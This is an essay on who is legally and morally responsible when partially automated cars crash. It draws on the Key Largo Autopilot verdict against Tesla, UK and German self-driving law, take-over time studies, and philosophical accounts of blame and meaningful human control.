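In September 2024, Pennsylvania authorities charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. The case may not establish what an attentive BlueCruise user should have done, because a court can decide whether drunk driving caused the deaths without addressing that question. Hands-free steering is unlikely to help her defence, since the state's drink-driving law covers anyone who drives, operates or is in actual physical control of a car.

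Criminal law has so far treated partial automation much like cruise control, at least in deciding who the driver is. Civil courts have looked more closely at what the manufacturer did.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that road, while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly injured.

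McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed, and that detecting stop signs was his job, not the car's. Both admissions appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided whether the victims' claims against Tesla should go to a jury.

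Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom replied that under Florida law an injury can have several causes, as long as each contributed substantially. McGee had accepted responsibility for the car, but he also called Autopilot a "copilot" and said he expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but believes his first mate can handle the ship. A driver can accept responsibility for a crash and still overestimate the car's ability to prevent one.

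The victims' experts identified design defects that could have encouraged this belief. Tesla stated in its manual that automatic steering was only for motorways and similar roads, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The monitoring system was also easy to get round. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had ignored enough warnings to be locked out of Autopilot 23 times. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and shifting into drive again. One of the lockouts happened on the trip that ended in the crash.

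Causation was the weakest part of the case. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, as other drivers had at that junction. Bloom held that the victims did not have to rule this out with certainty to get a trial. She dismissed two of their claims, one because there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the other because the victims had not themselves relied on Tesla's misleading statements.

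### Sixty-seven per cent and thirty-three

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

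It also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million for a crash that the jury blamed mainly on someone else. The victims could recover from both McGee and Tesla because McGee failed in his duty to watch the road and Tesla failed in its duty to sell a reasonably safe product.

A driver who sued Tesla over her own injuries would do much worse with the same percentages of fault. Suppose she lost $1 million. A few states would let her recover $330,000, but most would give her nothing, because they bar claims by people who are mostly to blame for their own injuries. This situation is more typical, since most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, as Marquette University Law School points out. Its earlier article, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, reports that the driver in the first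 trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking and that the jury did not blame Tesla at all.

Tesla is trying to overturn the Benavides verdict. Bloom refused to set it aside in February, finding that the evidence more than supported it (Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In September, the victims' side told that court that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

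The court could also cut the punitive award without disturbing the finding that both were at fault. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share, the limit is about $128 million, and the $200 million award would be $72 million too high. Bloom used three times the victims' total losses, or $387 million, which puts the award within the limit.

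### Is "Autopilot" misleading?

Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because everyone knows that it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant question was instead whether everyone knows that it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she left that to the jury. She called the name Autopilot "a potentially confusing term" and noted evidence from Tesla's own surveys that a significant number of consumers believed a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

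The messages on the car's screen didn't settle the matter either, because Bloom classed them as instructions, not warnings. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention the risk of death or serious injury. The manual did mention that risk, but McGee had never read it. His failure to read it would normally have defeated the claim, but the manual was available only in electronic form and an expert testified that its warnings were hard to find, so a jury could blame Tesla for his not having read them.

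Another judge, Vince Chhabria in California, considered the name in a case about a Tesla driver who died in 2023 when the car hit a fire engine. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that he found it misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could decide the claim.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not need a crash to act against Tesla's marketing. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it announced that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were unlawfully misleading descriptions of systems that need a driver. The administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had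 already added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving, and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

Even so, Tesla sued on 13 February to challenge the decision. It argues that the department never showed that the names had misled customers, and that the company tells customers several times during a purchase that the cars are not autonomous (*Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions*, Tech Times, 2026).

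In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an order that had let California customers seeking refunds sue Tesla as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges saw no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement about their cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the advertising was true.

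None of these rulings excuses a driver from supervising. A misleading name can make a manufacturer liable, but McGee still received two-thirds of the blame.

### Where the duty to watch ends

With conditional automation (Level 3), the manufacturer tells the driver that she may look away from the road. Prosecuting her for not watching would make little sense, so countries that allow such systems have had to change the driver's duty.

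Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility most clearly between the driver and the company behind the system. The government must first authorise a car as self-driving, meaning that it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The person in the driver's seat is then a *user-in-charge*, and while the system is driving, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with that company. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

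A user-in-charge whose car accelerated to 69 mph in a 50 mph zone would therefore have the defence that Packin lacked. But the immunity applies only to authorised cars, so a driver supervising even the most capable Level 2 system has none, however rarely she needs to intervene. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to believe that a car with such a system drives itself.

The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole regime working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no driver in Britain has the immunity yet.

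Under Germany's 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, whoever switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver, but she may turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls. She must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system signals her to, or when it is obvious from the circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended. A driver reading a report will probably notice a burst tyre, but it is much less clear whether she should notice that it has started to snow.

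In Germany, injured people can usually claim from the car's registered keeper without proving that anybody was at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she wasn't at fault, which she may be able to do if she was using the system properly.

UN Regulation 157 sets technical requirements for Level 3 lane-keeping systems and leaves guilt and compensation to national law. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. The car has to check that the driver is available to take over, for example by detecting whether their eyes are open, but it doesn't have to make them watch the road.

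The German rules and the UN regulation are in force, but very few drivers can make use of them, and carmakers have been retreating from Level 3. In late 2026, nearly everyone who lets a car steer still has to supervise it.

### Ten seconds to take over

Under Regulation 157, a car that signals the driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 95 km/h, the highest speed Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot allows, the car covers 264 metres in that time. After a severe fault, it may begin to stop immediately.

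Most people in experiments respond well within ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent.

An average takeover time is not very reassuring if the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take back control on a simulated motorway at their own pace, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The longest times suggest that some people want more than ten seconds when nothing forces them to hurry, but they don't show that these drivers couldn't have met a deadline.

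In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control. A driver can therefore respond in three seconds, as the law requires, and still steer unsteadily for the next half minute.

The British immunity ends when the user-in-charge takes control or when the time allowed for taking over runs out, so someone who responds at once becomes answerable for the driving sooner than someone who waits. Courts would presumably consider how recently she had taken over, but the Act gives her a small reason to delay. If she doesn't respond at all, the car must still deal safely with the situation, but she loses her immunity once the time is up.

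### One duty, or more for manufacturers?

For systems below Level 3, the dispute is over whether the law should place nearly all of the duty on the driver or require more of manufacturers as their systems do more. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business and insurance groups filed in support of Tesla's appeal, argues for the first view.

A single duty is easy to understand. The person in the driver's seat must watch the road whether the car only holds its speed or also changes lanes, and she can't use a feature as an excuse for not watching. The Chamber adds that juries judge old designs with hindsight. It argues that in 2019 ordinary buyers did not expect a car to restrict where they could use Autopilot, to watch them with a camera, or to brake for a vehicle parked off the road. Tesla supposedly needed these features only because it had already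 added Autopilot, since nobody claimed that every car needed them. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by offering no assistance at all.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict against Tesla or reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

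The Chamber is right that liability can discourage useful technology. That would be a serious worry if juries were punishing carmakers for emergency braking, which clearly prevents crashes, but the evidence that automatic steering prevents them is much weaker. Some of the missing safeguards also already existed in 2019, when Super Cruise had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped motorways. A system with that restriction would not have been steering on McGee's road.

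The case for wider duties rests on what the manufacturer knows and controls. Although a driver can choose to look up, the manufacturer decides where the system will switch on, how soon it warns her, and how easily she can restart it after ignoring the warnings. Tesla's car had recorded McGee's 23 lockouts, and a longer wait after each one would barely have inconvenienced attentive drivers. As a system takes over more of the driving, these design choices have more influence on whether the driver supervises it. The law can give manufacturers duties over these choices without reducing the driver's duties.

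The Chamber would rather leave such choices to engineers and safety regulators than to juries. That would be reasonable if American regulators had set the rules, but in 2026 the NTSB was still asking NHTSA to require adequate driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. Without such a rule, manufacturers learn from juries what was adequate, which took more than six years in McGee's case.

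## Whether drivers can fairly be blamed for failing to monitor

The Key Largo jury assigned George McGee 67% of the responsibility for the crash to divide the damages. How much blame he deserves is a separate question, which depends on what he could have done.

Having a duty, causing harm and deserving blame do not always go together. A driver who has an unforeseeable stroke at the wheel may kill someone, but nobody should blame her. A driver who reads a message for five seconds on an empty motorway breaks her duty to watch and deserves some blame, although she harms nobody. If another driver reads for the same five seconds and hits a stopped car, most people will blame her much more, even though both drivers behaved the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether that extra blame is fair.

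Below Level 3, every driver has a duty to watch the road. The argument for going easier on some of those who fail starts from human limits:

1. People deserve full blame for an omission only if they could reasonably have avoided it.
2. Supervising a reliable system for long periods is more than most people can reasonably keep up.
3. So drivers whose supervision lapses do not deserve full blame.

The conclusion leaves room for such drivers to deserve some blame.

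### Blame for what people fail to notice

A driver whose mind wanders stops watching without deciding to. Philosophers call this an *unwitting omission*. *Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2024) traces such omissions to negligence, mistaken beliefs, poor judgement, or failures of attentiveness and vigilance. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* gives the examples of someone who leaves a dog in a car on a hot day and someone who forgets to pick up something from the shop as promised. Most people blame them both, although neither seems to have been aware of the omission or in control of it.

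The first premise survives these apparent counterexamples if Murray and Vargas (2020) are right. They argue in *Vigilance and Control* that many unwitting omissions are failures of appropriate vigilance, which they treat as a kind of self-control. On this view, the dog's owner is to blame because she was able to keep the dog in mind and didn't. The premise requires only that she could have avoided the omission, not that she was aware of it at the time. A driver can likewise deserve blame for a lapse she never noticed, as long as she was able to stay alert and had a fair chance to do so. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

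### Difficult or impossible?

People get worse at supervising over time in some experiments, but that doesn't mean they can't supervise. Participants in the simulator studies often still caught most hazards at the end, and new users on real roads stayed attentive with a researcher beside them. Worse average performance is a reason to expect more lapses, but it doesn't prove that a particular driver couldn't have avoided her lapse.

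A driver may be able to avoid any one lapse without being able to avoid them all, however. Suppose a conscientious driver is inattentive for 2% of the time she uses partial automation, and her car needs her to act at 50 unpredictable moments over the years she owns it. The chance that she misses at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

No single lapse is inevitable for a driver monitoring an assistance system, but she is more likely than not to miss something eventually. If she then hits somebody, it seems harsh to treat her as unusually careless.

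The same reasoning applies to people who steer for themselves. They daydream too, and others still blame them when they hit a cyclist. The supervising driver has a further excuse only if the system makes lapses more likely in a way she can't easily prevent. The simulator evidence supports this fairly well, but the road evidence supports it much less, so the second premise is too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that automatic steering makes lapses more likely and that drivers often can't feel them coming. That is a reason to blame drivers less when their minds wander, but they are still partly to blame.

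The difficulty of sustained monitoring does not reduce the blame for picking up a phone, because nearly everyone can leave a phone alone for an hour, though it may be dull. The San Antonio driver's case falls in between. He was probably checking his directions, and each of his last looks at the screen was short enough to seem reasonable by itself. But two warnings within half a minute had given him good reason to notice his pattern of looking away.

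### The decision to switch the system on

Unlike someone watching a radar screen on a long patrol, a driver can stop supervising whenever she likes by switching the system off and steering herself. So even if she couldn't have stayed attentive while supervising the system, she could have chosen to drive without it.

Philosophers call this move *tracing*. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses the standard example of a drunk driver. She may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea instead, we could not trace the crash back to such a choice.

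A driver who stops paying attention while using partial automation is easier to blame than one who unknowingly drank drugged tea, but harder to blame than a drunk driver. Far fewer people know that their attention may slip while the car steers than know that alcohol impairs driving. Drivers may also not notice that they are getting drowsy, since participants whose eyes closed more often in a simulator did not feel significantly sleepier. Using the system is also legal, and carmakers encourage it. The driver could rest or steer for a while every half hour, even if she doesn't feel tired, but it is hard to blame her for not doing this when nobody advised her to.

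How much a driver can be blamed for a lapse because she chose to switch the system on therefore depends on what she knew at the time. After 23 Autopilot lockouts in three months, McGee had unusually good evidence that he wasn't supervising the system properly, but he kept using it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a pilot helps in judging drivers who know less. In an emergency, pilots of modern aircraft normally defer to systems that steer the plane away from collisions. Before flying, a pilot is supposed to check that such a system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later can't avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them let him down, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers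 must not make the check unduly difficult.

Car owners can check how a driver assistance system behaves by reading the manual and trying out the controls. A Mach-E owner who did both would still not have learned that adaptive cruise control (ACC) ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, because Ford left that rule out of the manual.

### Three crashes

Suppose a driver using plain cruise control runs into a slow lorry. Cruise control never slows for lorries, and she had been braking for them herself all morning. Steering also kept bringing her eyes back to the road. She wasn't relying on a system that usually braked for her, so the argument from human limits hardly excuses her. She deserves about as much blame as if she had been holding the speed with her foot. If she was drowsy after an hour of it, she should have stopped, as any tired driver should.

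A second driver is watching the road while using hands-free partial automation at 75 mph. She sees a stopped car 130 metres ahead, waits one second to see whether her own car will brake, and hits the stopped car at about 48 mph. She misjudged what her car would do, and its good record had encouraged that mistake. If she had been using cruise control, she would have had no reason to wait, and the delay would have been much harder to excuse.

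The system's scope affects how much blame she deserves, and the size of that effect depends on what she had been told. If nobody had told her that the car doesn't respond to stationary vehicles at that speed, she deserves little blame. If the car had clearly warned her, she deserves more, though perhaps still not full blame. Despite such instructions, more than a quarter of the drivers on the test track hit an object they were looking at, and an error that common isn't gross carelessness. But most of the drivers avoided the object, so the error is avoidable.

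The third driver, also using partial automation, is reading messages when she hits the stopped car. She chose to read and could have waited. A system that steers makes reading easier and more tempting, but she was just as able to leave the phone alone as a driver using cruise control, so both can fairly be blamed for reading. The judgment would change with conditional automation (Level 3), because the manufacturer would have told her that she could look away.

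The carmaker may also deserve blame for the third crash, for instance if its monitoring system counted glances of a fifth of a second as attention. That need not reduce the driver's blame. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues against the common idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. How responsible someone is depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. Compensation does have to be shared out, because the victims' losses are a fixed sum. McGee's 67% is his share of that sum, and he could deserve full blame even though Tesla had to pay a third.

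The second driver's blame is lower for another reason. What the carmaker failed to tell her affected what she could reasonably have known.

### How people divide the blame

In practice, people often treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among those involved. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, found that people assigned less punishment to someone who caused a death with others than to someone who did so alone. They attribute this to participants' judgement that each group member had contributed less to the outcome.

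If the same thing happened with cars, people should be more lenient towards a driver who shares control with a machine. Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) looked at this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using five studies of invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the versions closest to partial automation, the car drove and a person had to monitor it and correct its errors. In others, the person drove and the car was the backup.

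When a person and a machine shared the driving, one as main driver and the other as backup, and only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, they blamed the person more than the machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, the person scored about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale that combined ratings of blame and of causing the death. A machine acting as main driver scored 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it had done exactly the same thing in both cases.

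Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too easy on manufacturers, but the gap they found shrank as their studies became more realistic. It was about 11 points when participants read mock newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles in the last study. That difference is statistically significant but small, and real jurors hear far more than a news story. The Key Largo jury blamed the driver more than Tesla, as one would expect from these studies, but it was not lenient with Tesla.

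Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked whether people consider a driver's abilities when assigning blame. Each of their 250 participants read one of five versions of a story in which a partially automated car suddenly prompts the driver to take over, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. The driver had been either attentive or distracted for seconds or minutes by the entertainment system or wandering thoughts.

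Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take control. They still blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than the attentive driver, and whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. Participants also did not shift any blame to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to act. Overall, they blamed the manufacturer more than 50 points less than the driver.

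It is reasonable to blame a driver more for using the entertainment system, but blaming her just as much for a wandering mind is harder to defend if automation makes minds wander. Participants may not have known that it does. Beckers and colleagues hadn't told them about the research, and 201 of the 250 never or rarely drove such a car. Only about 50 people read each version, so the study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

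### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though that person had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. As the aircraft's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American headlines concentrated on the pilots,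 although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

During the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which misled them. The official inquiry acknowledged such problems but still described the equipment as good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

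Elish also applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who was seen on video glancing down before the crash. But the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving.

These cases are good reminders to look past the last person who could have acted. But a moral crumple zone exists only where someone is blamed undeservedly, so applying the term to the Uber driver already assumes something about how much blame she deserves. She may have been one of several people at fault, and the others' fault doesn't clear her. Elish also doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators couldn't see the malfunction, and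 the blame went to the manufacturer.

Of the three drivers above, the one who waited a second too long is the most likely to become a moral crumple zone. An investigator could truthfully report that she had a clear view and a working brake pedal and did nothing. The driver reading messages isn't one, though a carmaker might still welcome the focus on her.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

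In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) has the opposite worry, that there may be nobody left to blame. He starts from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

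This works because the operator learns what the machine will do from the operating manual or, in the case of a candle, from common knowledge. In Matthias's terms, the manual transfers control from the maker to the operator. But when a machine keeps learning while in use, neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias's argument fits supervised cars poorly. A driver can't predict which red light her car will run, but she knows that it makes mistakes and she can brake. That gives her enough control to be responsible for at least the mistakes that leave her time to act. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers, so someone may be to blame even when the machine is unpredictable.

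His account of manuals is more useful here. If a manual transfers control by specifying how the machine behaves, a manual that omits an important rule transfers less control. By this reasoning, Ford kept some of the responsibility for what happens when a Mach-E approaches a stationary car at 75 mph.

A real gap in responsibility is still possible. A carmaker might test its system and warn drivers as well as anyone could ask, and the driver might watch the road faithfully, yet the car might swerve too suddenly for her to correct it. Nobody would deserve blame for that crash, though someone could still owe compensation. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of such losses through taxes and insurance.

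### Meaningful human control

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Some armed forces thought it was enough to have a human operator somewhere in the chain of decisions. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too loose because the operator may have little information and very little time, and may be inclined to accept whatever the machine proposes. A driver with 1.7 seconds to notice that her car isn't braking has much the same problem.

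Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that a system must meet. Under the *tracking* condition, it must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system can fail this condition even when it gets the right result. They describe software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly in photographs, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

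The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army can fail to meet this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Partial automation goes wrong in much the same way, with a carmaker's engineers in the programmers' position and drivers in the commanders'.

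The framework suggests practical remedies, such as better training and licensing, and research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do what designers expect of them. But it has weaknesses as a test of who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count. A driver has the same reason to brake for a stopped car at 75 mph as at 50, so a Mach-E that brakes only at the lower speed doesn't track her reasons. It does track Ford's reason for the limit, which was to avoid braking for bridges. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that lawyers still find the concept vague and dispute it.

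Someone other than the driver can also easily meet the tracing condition. A single engineer at Ford who understands the rule about stationary vehicles and accepts responsibility for it would be enough to meet the condition, even if no driver had ever heard of the rule. Meeting the condition this way would help establish whom to blame after a crash, but it wouldn't help the driver prevent one.

### Steering together

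Most Level 2 cars steer until the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel to take over. With *haptic shared control*, the kind of design the NTSB favours, the driver and the system both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver can feel what the system is doing.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared control with traded control in a simulator at Delft. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and they had to overtake slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. Each person drove once without assistance, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. Under traded control, a push on the wheel above a small threshold gave the driver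 full control, and the system gradually took over again after the driver let go.

On every assisted drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers with shared control responded faster (by 1.33 standard deviations), came less close to a collision and used less force on the wheel. Their ratings suggested that they felt more in control and understood the car better.

The difference in response times probably overstates the benefit of shared control. In that condition, the researchers counted a driver as having responded as soon as her force on the wheel conflicted with the system's, and a driver who is already pushing may meet that test before she notices the motorcyclist. Each drive also lasted less than two minutes and included a system failure, and the researchers had warned participants that the system might fail. The experiment therefore can't show whether shared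 control keeps people alert through an hour in which nothing goes wrong.

Drivers felt fairly responsible under both arrangements, and their ratings did not differ significantly. Some participants said they felt less responsible when they weren't physically involved in the steering, and one said they felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced them into a move. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) also found no effect on felt responsibility or guilt when people in a money-sharing game made a joint decision with a machine instead of another person.

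A driver's sense of responsibility does not prove that she was able to prevent a crash. George and colleagues had told participants that they must intervene, and suspect that this instruction was enough to make participants feel responsible, even where the system made intervening harder. Feeling in control was also a poor guide to drivers' ability to prevent a crash, since those who reacted more slowly to the motorcyclist tended to report having more control.
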